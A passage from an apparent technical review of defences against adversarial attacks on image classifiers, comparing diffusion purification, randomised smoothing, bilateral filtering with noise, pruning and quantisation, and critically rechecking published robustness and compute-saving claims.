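The robust classifier was 23 points better than the best purifier against the attack it was trained on, but the purifiers were far better against the other two attacks, which neither had trained for. Their advantage on unseen attacks is the strongest argument for purification. The results also give a reason to combine the two methods, since each is stronger where the other is weaker. But the main experiments of Li, Liu and Du and their colleagues all use ordinarily trained classifiers, so they do not show whether a combination would keep both advantages. It might instead lose robustness, as most of the robust networks did when Croce and colleagues tested them with test-time defences.

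The protection against unfamiliar attacks also has limits. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion purifiers against an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes and has no fixed pixel budget. Both had 0.0% robust accuracy. Denoisers have trouble with such changes because the changes resemble the content of ordinary photographs.

### Computation and size

Diffusion purifiers usually run a large network many times for each image. Liu and colleagues varied the number of runs for a purifier that also adds noise during denoising. Their figures are somewhat too high because they come from a shorter attack, with 20 steps and 10 draws.

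| Runs per picture | Clean | Robust | Clean, after adversarial training | Robust, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.51% | 21.78% | 59.96% | 30.27% |
| 10 | 73.34% | 36.72% | 78.91% | 43.07% |
| 20 | 81.45% | 45.21% | 83.89% | 48.44% |
| 100 | 85.94% | 47.27% | 85.64% | 51.46% |

After adversarial training, the purifier did better under attack with 20 runs than it had with 100. Using a sampler that adds no noise during denoising, Li and colleagues cut their purifier to a single run and still had 45.7% robust accuracy, compared with 47.7% for five runs. Purification therefore does not have to be extremely slow, although every picture still has to pass through a second network.

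That network also adds many parameters, which count towards the capacity of the defended model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that current diffusion models are rather large for purification because they were built to generate images, and leave smaller ones to future work. A smaller model may be less robust. Under the strong attack, Liu and colleagues measured 41.02% for a purifier with a smaller diffusion network and 48.93% for DiffPure's larger one. The two purifiers are otherwise nearly equivalent, so size probably explains much of the difference. If so, the defence still needs the extra capacity, but in the purifier instead of the classifier.

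Evaluation also requires heavy computation. Testing 1,024 ImageNet pictures with the strong attack took Liu and colleagues about seven days on eight graphics processors. Adversarially training a classifier behind such a purifier would require attacking every training picture through the same long computation, unless the engineer used a shortcut like the single-step estimate.

Diffusion models can help adversarial training without this extra work at test time. The adversarially trained WRN-70-16 in the comparison above learned from about 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier's internal features to align with those of a diffusion model. Using generated images and feature alignment together consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the finished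 classifier runs without the diffusion model.

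## Noise and filtering with adversarial training

Like a diffusion purifier, randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image, but it then takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies. The result is guaranteed not to change under any attack below a certain size.

### Randomised smoothing

The method adds Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ to a picture x, classifies the result with a network F, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the class that F returns most often:

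$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[F(x+n)=c\big]$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move the picture to change this answer. If F returns the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below R is enough:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

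Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.64 for a vote of 90% to 10% and 1.16 for a vote of 99% to 1%.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. The noisy copies of two nearby pictures largely overlap, so the votes on them can't differ much. Moving the picture by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹ of any class's probability by at most d/σ. In the 90% to 10% example, the two classes are 2.56 apart on this scale. Each can move by at most 1/σ = 2 per unit of distance, so the gap shrinks by at most 4 per unit and can't close before a distance of 0.64.

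The proof makes no assumptions about F, so F can be an adversarially trained network or a denoiser followed by a classifier. But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it by sampling and accepts a small chance of error, usually 0.1%. Even if all 10,000 samples get the same class, the defender can only conclude that p_A is above about 99.93%, which limits R to 3.2σ.

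More noise allows guarantees at larger radii but makes pictures harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model that removes the noise in one step before classification. With σ = 0.25, accuracy on unmodified pictures was 86.6%, but no picture had a guarantee at radius 1. With σ = 1, 19.3% of pictures had one, but accuracy on unmodified pictures fell to 48.0%.

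### Adversarially training the smoothed classifier

Cohen and colleagues had trained F on noisy pictures. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training and left the certification procedure as it was. The obvious approach, ordinary adversarial training of F, gave noticeably weaker guarantees, because it prepares F for attacks on single pictures and not on the vote. Their own attack, SmoothAdv, lowers the average probability of the correct class over the noise:

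$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; -\log \mathbb{E}_n\big[F_y(x'+n)\big]$$

Here F_y is the probability that F assigns to the correct class y. Cohen and colleagues had suggested averaging the losses instead, which puts the logarithm inside the average, but found such attacks ineffective.

This difference can change which perturbation the attacker chooses. Suppose that, over two noise draws, one perturbation leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.0001, and another leaves it with 0.3 both times. The average losses are 4.6 and 1.2, so an attack that maximizes the average loss would choose the first perturbation. But the average probabilities are 0.49 and 0.30, so the second does more damage to the vote. The usual form of EOT also averages losses, so it may be a poor test of classifiers that add noise.

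One training step works like this:

1. Draw between one and eight noise patterns for each picture.
2. Run 1 to 10 steps of the attack, using the same noise patterns throughout to estimate the gradient.
3. Add each of those noise patterns to the attacked picture and train F on the results.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius. Each figure is for the best noise level at that radius. The last column gives Sun and colleagues' results for the diffusion denoiser.

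| Euclidean radius | Noise training | SmoothAdv training | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 57.0% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 48% | 38.2% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 28.6% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 11.2% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 4.9% |

Adversarial training raised certified accuracy by 11 to 16 points at these radii. A weak attack can't explain this gain, because the guarantee covers every attack. Salman and colleagues' certified accuracies were even higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' networks under an actual attack.

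Adversarial training improves a defence that uses noise. The experiment doesn't show whether adding noise improves an adversarially trained network, because a network without noise has no certificate to compare.

### Where certified accuracy stands

The diffusion denoiser did worse than SmoothAdv at large radii, even though it is several years newer. Both the denoiser and the classifier behind it were off-the-shelf models with no training for this task. On ImageNet, the newer method does better at small radii. At radius 0.5, Sun and colleagues report 64.4% for a denoiser and classifier with about 860 million parameters combined, compared with 56% for SmoothAdv and 49% for noise training alone. At radius 2, SmoothAdv is ahead, with 28% against 24%.

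Recent work has mainly tried to fit the noise and the classifier to each other. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose a noise level for each image, and fine-tune the classifier at those levels. This gave 45.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, against 39.2% for the previous method of this type. The best single noise level still does better at that radius, but a single system now gives useful guarantees at both small and large radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the fact that denoisers tend to misjudge the noise and so give the classifier unfamiliar images. Retraining the classifier raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at radius 1.25.

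These guarantees are hard to compare with the usual results because they limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than the change to each value. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the perturbation has a length of 1.74. At radius 1.75, SmoothAdv certified 24% of pictures. The best plain adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, though without any guarantee. Part of the gap exists because a ball of radius 1.74 also contains many perturbations that the 8/255 limit forbids.

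At 2/255 the conversion does less harm, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) certifies limits on each pixel value directly, without sampling. It reaches 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at a larger budget.

Other networks get a Euclidean guarantee by limiting how fast their output can change. According to Brau and colleagues, such a network can certify an image in a single pass, while smoothing needs many. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 draws. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the single-pass approach to networks with billions of parameters. But the best certified accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10 without extra training images is 49.0% at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), from an earlier network. SmoothAdv had reached 58% at the larger radius of 0.5.

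### Bilateral filtering with adversarial training

A bilateral filter has no guarantee, but needs far less computation than a vote. It replaces the value at position p with a weighted average of the values at nearby positions q:

$$T(x)_p = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x_p-x_q|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right)x_q$$

The first weight falls with distance and the second with the difference in colour, while W_p makes the weights add up to 1. If σ_r is 0.05, a neighbour that differs by 8/255 gets a colour weight of 0.82, so the filter averages away much of a difference that small. A neighbour across an edge that differs by 0.2 gets a colour weight of 0.0003 and has almost no influence.

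In *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, Ratzlaff and Li (2018) first tested the bilateral filter against attackers who did not know about it. With settings chosen by hand, the filter restored the network's original answer for 94% to 99% of attacked ImageNet pictures. They then built the filter into the network as a differentiable first layer, so that attacks could follow the gradient through it, and called the result BFNet.

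Without adversarial training, BFNet shows clear signs of gradient masking. At a budget of 1.0, an attacker could turn every picture a uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. Yet a ten-step attack succeeded on only about 70% of pictures, while single-step FGSM succeeded on 99.8%, so the filter was probably interfering with the iterative attack.

They then trained BFNet with PGD on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues. Under 20 steps of PGD, BFNet's accuracy was 50.4%, compared with the 45.6% they list for the original network. Clean accuracy was almost the same (87.1% and 87.3%). But under FGSM, BFNet did slightly worse than the original (55.2% against 56.1%), although a filter that removed perturbations should have helped against both attacks.

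The MNIST results are more suspicious. BFNet had 98.0% accuracy under PGD but only 95.5% under FGSM, so the one-step attack again reduced accuracy more than the iterative one. The gain of almost five points on CIFAR-10 may still be partly real, but confirming it would require a stronger attack.

### Adding noise before the filter

Stalder and colleagues combine the two methods. Their preprocessor adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and then applies a bilateral filter many times, both in training and in use. The noise has a variance of 0.032, or a standard deviation of about 0.18 (46 on the 0-to-255 scale). The first filter covers a 5-by-5 window with σ_r = 0.1, and later ones cover 3-by-3 windows with σ_r = 0.05. The spatial setting σ_s is 10, so within such small windows the filter weights depend almost entirely on differences in colour rather than distance.

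The noise is large compared with these colour settings. Two neighbouring pixels with the same original value typically differ by about 0.25 after the noise is added, and the filter treats that difference much like an edge. Each pass can therefore remove only part of the noise, which may be why repeated filtering worked best.

This noise is too weak for a useful certificate. Even if a vote over 10,000 noisy copies were unanimous, the guarantee would have a radius of 0.57 and cover changes of only about 2.6/255 per pixel value. A guarantee covering 8/255 would require the network to make no more than about one mistake in 10²² draws. Stalder and colleagues don't use a vote anyway, so the evidence for their defence consists of measurements under attack.

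### The geometric argument

Their theory concerns the adversarial volume around a picture, which is the total volume of points within the attacker's limit r that the network gets wrong and a person would get right. They hold this volume fixed and ask which shape would be worst for each defence.

An ideal filter pulls a perturbed picture back towards the original. If it halves every deviation, an attacker with a limit of 8 can only produce a deviation of 4 after filtering, and so can't reach misclassified regions near the edge of the limit. The filter helps least when the misclassified region is a long, thin tube that extends almost to the original picture.

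Adding noise moves the attacked image in a random direction. If the region where the network misclassifies images is thin, the noisy image probably lands outside it and the network answers correctly. Noise helps least when that region is a thick ball, because most noisy copies stay inside it.

A region must be thick and close to the original input to defeat both defences. Because the decision boundary is connected, the region also needs a tube linking it to the rest of the boundary. The tube uses some of the fixed volume, leaving less for the thick ball. Stalder and colleagues conclude that the two defences together should withstand more kinds of attack than either alone.

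The argument relies on several idealisations:

- The filter leaves every clean picture exactly as it was and shrinks every deviation from it. They acknowledge that all real filters break the first condition. A bilateral filter may also break the second if the attacker creates something that looks like an edge.
- Classes are well separated, every picture clearly belongs to one class, and the network classifies clean pictures with high certainty.
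- Distances are Euclidean, although most of the experiments limit changes to each pixel value.
- The network makes almost no mistakes outside the attacker's limit.

The last assumption is a serious problem at the noise level they use. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 9.9, while the longest perturbation allowed at 8/255 has a length of 1.74. Nearly every noisy copy therefore lands far outside the region the theory describes. Filtering brings these copies part of the way back, but the outcome depends on how the network classifies pictures this distant.

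The formula for noise also fails as a prediction. At this noise level, it limits the attacker's success to about 14% even if every point within the limit is misclassified, but in the paper's experiment with noise alone, an attack reduced accuracy from 68.5% to 12.0%. The geometry is a reasonable intuition for why the two methods might complement each other, but it does not explain the measured robustness.

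### The preprocessor without adversarial training

They first tested the parts on CIFAR-10 with EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, and a budget of about 8/255. The ℓ∞ attack in the table takes ten steps and uses one noise draw at each. The EOT attack takes 50 steps and averages two draws. The last network had a fast form of adversarial training, and the others had ordinary training.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | EOT attack |
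|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ten filters | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten filters, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
| Noise, then ten filters | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then 50 filters in use | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, the filter alone raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and noise alone by 25.3, but noise followed by ten filters raised it by about 36. Stalder and colleagues regard this more-than-additive gain as support for their theory, but it may have a simpler explanation. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a filter that makes the attack slightly harder has no visible effect on a network that the attack breaks easily. After noise has raised accuracy to 25%, the same small effect can let the network classify many more images correctly.

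The results also depend heavily on the attack. Noise with 50 filters nearly matched fast adversarial training under the ℓ∞ attack, but was almost ten points behind under the EOT attack. Even the EOT attack used only two draws per step, which is very few for noise this strong. AutoAttack's randomised version uses 20.

The more-than-additive gain disappeared on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 4/255. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 10.9% without a defence, 27.0% with filters, 38.2% with noise and 37.9% with noise followed by filters. Reversing the order gave 39.8%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Filters therefore helped on their own, as Ratzlaff and Li had expected for larger images, but added almost nothing when combined with noise.

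Stalder and colleagues suggest that the separate gains may already have reached a ceiling, but clean accuracy was about 87%, which left plenty of room for improvement. The noise in this experiment also had about three times the variance, and it may have hidden whatever the filter would have removed.

### The headline result

In their main experiments, they put the preprocessor in front of wide residual networks and used TRADES for adversarial training. The best network was a WRN-82-12 with 20 filters in training and 100 at inference. It reached 74.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under standard AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues, a larger WRN-94-16. Under the version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise, the WRN-82-12's accuracy was 73.00%.

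The second figure is fairer because standard AutoAttack does not average over the noise, which weakens it against the new network. The WRN-94-16 has no randomness, so the same attack works at full strength against it. At 73.00%, the new network is 0.7 points below the WRN-94-16 and does not set a record. Its clean accuracy is also lower, at 90.12% against 93.68%.

Stalder and colleagues describe their result as second on AutoAttack and third overall. The network ahead of theirs on AutoAttack uses MeanSparse and scored 75.28%. But RobustBench now lists its robust accuracy as 73.10%, because an attack using BPDA was more successful than AutoAttack. The same network without MeanSparse has 73.71%, so the apparent 1.6-point gain from MeanSparse has disappeared.

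This precedent is worrying because the gain from noise and filtering is just as small for a large network. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-12 scored 71.41% under AutoAttack without a preprocessor, 1.6 points below the 73.00% with one. The comparison somewhat favors the network without a preprocessor, which trained on three times as many synthetic images. For smaller networks, the gain under the averaged attack was between about two and seven points.

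### The custom attack

Stalder and colleagues also designed TABPDA, an attack specifically for their preprocessor. It leaves out the noise and computes the attack on images that have only passed through the filters. Since the noise averages to zero, they argue that these images are the preprocessor's true average output, so the attacker doesn't need to sample the noise repeatedly.

Filtering the noise-free picture gives the average output under zero-mean noise if the filter adds up fixed fractions of its inputs. A bilateral filter changes its weights according to the picture, so the two results can differ. Without noise, it leaves an edge of 0.2 almost untouched. With noise, the two sides of the edge often look alike by chance, and the filter mixes them. The average output is therefore blurrier than the picture TABPDA uses. TABPDA also omits the noise on the forward pass, although BPDA needs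 the real preprocessor there to be effective.

The results confirm that TABPDA is not especially strong. On the ImageNet subset, the undefended network kept 16.1% accuracy under TABPDA and 10.9% under the ordinary ℓ∞ attack. TABPDA was also weaker than the EOT attack against every version of the defence on that subset.

In tests of a WRN-28-4 and a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the preprocessor still raised robust accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the usual budget under every attack, including TABPDA. Stalder and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the gain is real. However, the averaged version of AutoAttack reduced the WRN-28-4's gain further, to 4.1 points.

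They suspect that the bilateral filter causes gradient masking by hiding useful gradients, and that TABPDA gets around this. Under ordinary attacks, the preprocessor's advantage grew at budgets above 8/255 and was especially large for Euclidean attacks, which the networks had not been trained on. Under TABPDA, the advantage did not grow noticeably at larger budgets.

If so, the masking also affected training. They acknowledge that the masking hinders the PGD attack used in adversarial training, and propose training on something like TABPDA instead. Thermometer encoding had the same problem and lost most of its measured robustness under a better attack. A drop that large seems unlikely here, because the noise and filters have already been tested against an attack that averages over the noise. But the training attack may have been too weak to remove some vulnerabilities.

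The results with more filters also call for caution. Using 50 filters instead of 10 at test time raised accuracy under the EOT attack from 18.9% to 30.8%, with hardly any loss of clean accuracy. The extra filters may remove more of the perturbation, but they also make the attacker compute gradients through a much longer chain of operations. An attacker could avoid this by finding perturbations with 10 filters and trying them on the version with 50. Stalder and colleagues do not report this test.

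They published their code, but no one appears to have independently re-evaluated the defence yet. A re-evaluation should also use far more than 50 attack steps, since attacks on random transformations can need over 1,000. The attack should lower the average probability of the correct class, as SmoothAdv does. Even a slightly stronger attack could remove the 1.6-point gain on the largest network.

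## How much capacity preprocessing saves, and how to spend a fixed budget

Noise and filtering added only 1.6 points to the largest network under the averaged attack, but up to 6.5 points to smaller ones. The preprocessor may be doing work that a small network lacks the capacity to do. If so, an engineer could choose a smaller network and use the savings for something else.

### Gains by network size

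Stalder and colleagues trained wide residual networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack. For networks with the preprocessor, it also gives robust accuracy under the version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. "Filters" is the number of bilateral filters in training and in use.

| Network | Epochs | Filters | Plain | With preprocessor, standard attack | With preprocessor, averaged attack | Gain, averaged attack |
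|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 400 | 10/50 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% | 4.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 400 | 10/50 | 61.60% | 68.56% | 63.68% | 2.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 400 | 20/80 | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% | 5.6 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 20/80 | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% | 6.5 |
| WRN-82-12 | 3,000 | 20/100 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% | 1.6 |

The preprocessor made up for a sixfold difference in network size on attacked images, but not on clean ones. WRN-28-4 (about 6 million parameters) with the preprocessor beat WRN-28-10 (about 36 million) without it by 5.6 points under the standard attack, but by only 0.8 points under the averaged one. A difference of 0.8 points could be due to chance with 10,000 test images, and each figure comes from a single training run. WRN-28-4 with the preprocessor was less accurate on clean images (86.32% against 88.96%).

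Higher up the table, WRN-28-10 with the preprocessor also nearly matched a plain network with about five times the parameters. After 2,400 epochs, it reached 70.9% under the averaged attack, while the plain WRN-82-12 reached 71.41%. The smaller network was again about 2.5 points less accurate on clean images.

Robust accuracy rises so slowly with network size that a slightly weak attack can greatly overstate how many parameters preprocessing saves. Of the two plain networks trained for 400 epochs, the larger has six times the parameters and 3.3 points more robust accuracy. At that rate, the 4.1-point gain for WRN-28-4 is equivalent to about nine times the parameters, while the nine-point gain under the standard attack would have been equivalent to more than a hundred times. If a better attack reduced the 4.1-point gain by one more point, the factor would fall from nine to about five.

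The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of capacity from that of compute, because the wider network took six times as much arithmetic to train. It lacks a plain WRN-28-4 trained for six times as long. Training WRN-28-10 for six times as many epochs, with 20 times as many synthetic images, added 2.8 points. If WRN-28-4 gained as much, it would reach about 61%, only slightly below its result with the preprocessor. That would fit Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that longer training can partly replace size.

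### Savings in training compute

Stalder and colleagues also fitted straight lines to robust accuracy as a function of the logarithm of training compute. One line covers their networks with the preprocessor, and the other covers plain networks from earlier papers. With x for the logarithm of the number of operations, the lines are

$$A_{\text{plain}} = 4.21\,x - 14.98 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{pre}} = 3.25\,x + 8.53$$

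They do not state the base of the logarithm, and they convert accuracies back into compute with the natural exponential, but only base ten fits their results. Training WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. For that amount of compute, the second line gives an accuracy of 72% with base ten, close to the measured 73.08%, but 155% with natural logarithms.

The slip affects the savings they report. They write that their networks need 15% to 50% of the compute that plain networks need for the same accuracy. With powers of ten, the lines give only about 3% to 11% for accuracies between 67% and 74%. They also write in the abstract that their best network used about 35% of the training compute of the leading one, but a direct count gives about 15%.

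These savings are larger than those claimed, but they are based on accuracy under standard AutoAttack, which is too weak for networks with random noise. The next table uses accuracy under the averaged attack instead, and compares the compute each network used with the compute a plain network would need for the same accuracy, according to the first line.

| Network and filters | Operations used | Operations for an equally robust plain network | Saving |
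|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 10/50 | 9.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 times |
| WRN-28-10, 10/50 | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | none |
| WRN-28-10, 20/80 | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 times |
| WRN-28-10, 20/80, longer training | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.4 times |
| WRN-82-12, 20/100 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 times |

Except in the second row, the savings agree with the "roughly 2–8×" in their abstract. A one-point error in robust accuracy changes each saving by a factor of about 1.7, so a 2.6× saving would disappear if a better attack lowered accuracy by two points.

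The line for the preprocessed networks is flatter, which suggests that plain networks would eventually catch up. The lines meet where

$$x = \frac{8.53 + 14.98}{4.21 - 3.25} \approx 24.5$$

The lines would cross at about 88% robust accuracy and about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 2,000 times the compute used for the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues. This estimate is very uncertain because the difference between the slopes is 0.96, with a standard error of about 0.5. Moving the difference up or down by one standard error, while keeping the lines the same distance apart at 10¹⁹ operations, puts the crossing anywhere from 10²²·⁶ to 10³¹ operations, and the lines may never cross.

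The flatter slope also depends on the attack. Fitting the five preprocessed networks in the table under the standard attack reproduces the published slope almost exactly. The same fit under the averaged attack gives a slope of about 4.8 (standard error 0.9), slightly steeper than the line for plain networks. Larger networks also had more filters, which could account for some of that rise. Still, these results provide no good evidence that the benefit fades as compute grows.

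### Why the gain might shrink

However, the gain over the plain network fell to 1.6 points for WRN-82-12. Stalder and colleagues suggest that robust accuracy may be approaching a ceiling near 90%, or that large networks may learn much the same transformation on their own.

A ceiling does not explain the drop very well. After 2,400 epochs, the plain WRN-28-10 was about 26 points below 90%, and the preprocessor closed a quarter of that gap. The plain WRN-82-12 was about 19 points below, and the preprocessor closed less than a tenth. If a lack of room for improvement were the only cause, these shares would probably be more alike.

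The gain from preprocessing grew from 5.6 to 6.5 points when WRN-28-10 trained for longer. It should have shrunk if longer training taught the network to imitate the preprocessor. The experiment did not vary network size separately, so larger networks could still be better at learning the transformation. One could test this by measuring how strongly the early layers of a plain WRN-82-12 suppress small differences between neighbouring pixels while keeping edges.

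Another possible explanation is that the baselines differ in strength. Stalder and colleagues trained the smaller plain networks themselves and got lower accuracies than earlier papers had reported for the same settings, though they do not know why. These networks are 2.3 to 2.9 points below the line for earlier work. The baseline for WRN-82-12 comes directly from Bartoldson and colleagues, so the preprocessor was compared with a stronger baseline there.

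If we use the line for earlier work as the baseline for every network, and the better filter setting where there are two, the gains become 1.7 points for WRN-28-4, 3.2 and 3.7 for WRN-28-10, and 2.4 for WRN-82-12. The gains no longer decline steadily with network size, so the uneven baselines probably explain much of the apparent decline, although the line may be less accurate for a network as small as WRN-28-4.

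The baseline for WRN-82-12 also had three times as many synthetic images as the preprocessed network, but this may not have mattered much. Synthetic images made up 70% of the training data, so the preprocessed network trained on each of its synthetic images only about twice.

### Measuring the saving directly

Measuring directly how much capacity preprocessing saves requires training plain and preprocessed networks of several widths with the same total compute. The existing results include only two widths at the same depth, and only one filter setting was tested at both.

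A cleaner experiment would use at least four widths at a fixed depth, with the same filter setting and synthetic images throughout. Several runs per width would show how much of a one-point difference is due to chance. Because the saving depends heavily on the attack, the evaluator would also have to keep strengthening the attack until accuracy stopped falling.

Recording robust accuracy on the training images would also help, because a preprocessor that frees capacity should make it easier for small networks to fit attacked training images. If robust accuracy improves only on the test images, the preprocessor is helping in some other way, such as by giving the network useful information about images, as the thresholding filters of Schmidt and colleagues did on MNIST.

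Eighteen training runs with networks no larger than a WRN-28-4 would take about five days on four ordinary graphics cards, since one WRN-28-4 takes about seven hours. Training against attacks that average over the noise would take longer.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning is another way to get a small robust network, and it tests whether a network needs all its parameters. The usual method starts with an adversarially trained network and gives every weight an importance score. It attacks the subnetwork formed by the highest-scoring weights, adjusts the scores to lower the adversarial loss, and then retrains the weights it keeps. Sparsity is the share of weights removed.

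*Adversarial Pruning* (2024) retested many of these methods with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. HARP, which also learns how many weights to remove from each layer, started from a ResNet-18 with 49.48% robust accuracy. It kept 45.40% at 90% sparsity and 45.50% at 99%. Removing the smallest weights instead left 39.69% and 30.04% at the same sparsities. The retest also found that original papers that relied on PGD, a weaker attack, had overstated robustness by up to 6.4 points.

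*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) made the choice of which weights to keep more stable by training the weights' scores to tolerate small changes. Combined with HARP, it gave WRN-28-4, the small network from the preprocessing experiments, 51.28% robust accuracy at 80% sparsity, 51.04% at 95% (about 300,000 remaining weights) and 44.93% at 99%. These networks trained without the synthetic images that Stalder and colleagues used, so the accuracies themselves are not comparable with theirs.

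A robust classifier nearly as good as WRN-28-4 can fit into a twentieth of its weights, which weakens the idea that WRN-28-4 gains from preprocessing because it has too few parameters. The preprocessor may instead make a good solution easier to find, which would fit Liu and colleagues' argument that small networks often fail because training goes wrong.

Pruning individual weights leaves the network's width unchanged, however, and width may matter more than the number of weights. Removing whole filters is a stricter test because it reduces width. The best filter-pruning method in *Adversarial Pruning* lost little on ResNet-18, scoring 45.58% at 50% sparsity and 44.30% at 90%. Removing filters also speeds up a network on ordinary hardware, while scattered zeros usually need special support.

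Pruning too much of a network reduces its robustness. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024) tests its method, HARP, on a ResNet-18 with 43.56% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. After pruning with HARP, accuracy under the attack was 42.07% at 99% sparsity and 34.31% at 99.9%. Two competing methods fell to 10% at 99.9%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, robust accuracy drops at much lower sparsity. A ResNet-50 pruned with the method from Piras and colleagues had 34.60% robust accuracy at 80% sparsity and 25.61% at 90%. Capacity seems to be a real constraint on ImageNet, so it would be a better place than CIFAR-10 to look for a preprocessor that saves capacity.

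Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, explain how compression can make a network more vulnerable to attack. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix, whose singular values are how much it stretches the input in different directions. If the squares of the singular values add up to 1 and 100 directions share that total equally, each has a singular value of 0.1. If compression concentrates the total equally in four directions, each has a singular value of 0.5, so an attacker who finds one of them gets five times the effect. Barsbey and colleagues found that this vulnerability persists under adversarial training. The explanation applies to removing whole units and to low-rank compression, where a few directions dominate, and less clearly to removing scattered weights.

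Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. PwoA, a method in *Adversarial Pruning*, distils from a robust network while pruning. Starting from the same ResNet-18 as HARP, it kept 45.35% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity but only 28.95% at 99%. On VGG16, robust accuracy fell from 45.09% to 30.49% at 90% sparsity. Distillation therefore gave no advantage at high sparsity, although these results do not cover the more common approach of distilling into a small network with all its weights.

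### Low-precision networks

Engineers can also use quantisation inside the network, storing its weights or activations (the outputs of its hidden units) with fewer bits to make it smaller. Rounding the input can remove a small perturbation, so one might expect rounding activations to do the same.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found the opposite in ordinarily trained networks. A WRN-28-10 had 39.3% accuracy under FGSM with full-precision activations, 30.2% with five bits and 19.0% with four, although clean accuracy hardly changed. The perturbation is small in the image but grows as it passes through the layers, often enough to push activations into another rounding level, and rounding then enlarges the error. After the first layer, rounding to three bits reduced the difference between clean and attacked activations only for perturbations up to about 3/255.

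Growth from layer to layer adds up quickly. If each of 28 layers stretches a perturbation by 10%, it ends up about 14 times as large. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss that discourages stretching:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \big\|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\big\|^2$$

W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is zero, the matrix preserves lengths, so the perturbation does not grow.

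They combined this with PGD training and one-bit activations on CIFAR-10. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy rose from 44% to 50%, while clean accuracy rose from 86.6% to 87.5%. Accuracy against attacks made for a different network also rose, from 83% to 86%, which suggests the gain is not just gradient masking, since masking usually does not help against such attacks. But the evaluation used only ten PGD steps and predated AutoAttack.

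Most of this gain may come from the penalty. In the experiments without adversarial training, the penalty alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 39.3% to 49.1%, and adding rounding raised it to at most 51.8%. A separate test with PGD training and no penalty also supports this. Rounding a ResNet-18's activations to two bits lowered robust accuracy from 50.51% to 48.90% and clean accuracy from 83.47% to 78.97%.

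Lin and colleagues also re-created an earlier defence that passed activations through the tanh function before rounding. It had 71.03% accuracy under direct PGD attack but only 61.57% under attacks made for another network, a sign that the apparent 20-point gain was gradient masking.

Panda and colleagues combined binary weights and activations with coarse inputs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, always under single-step FGSM.

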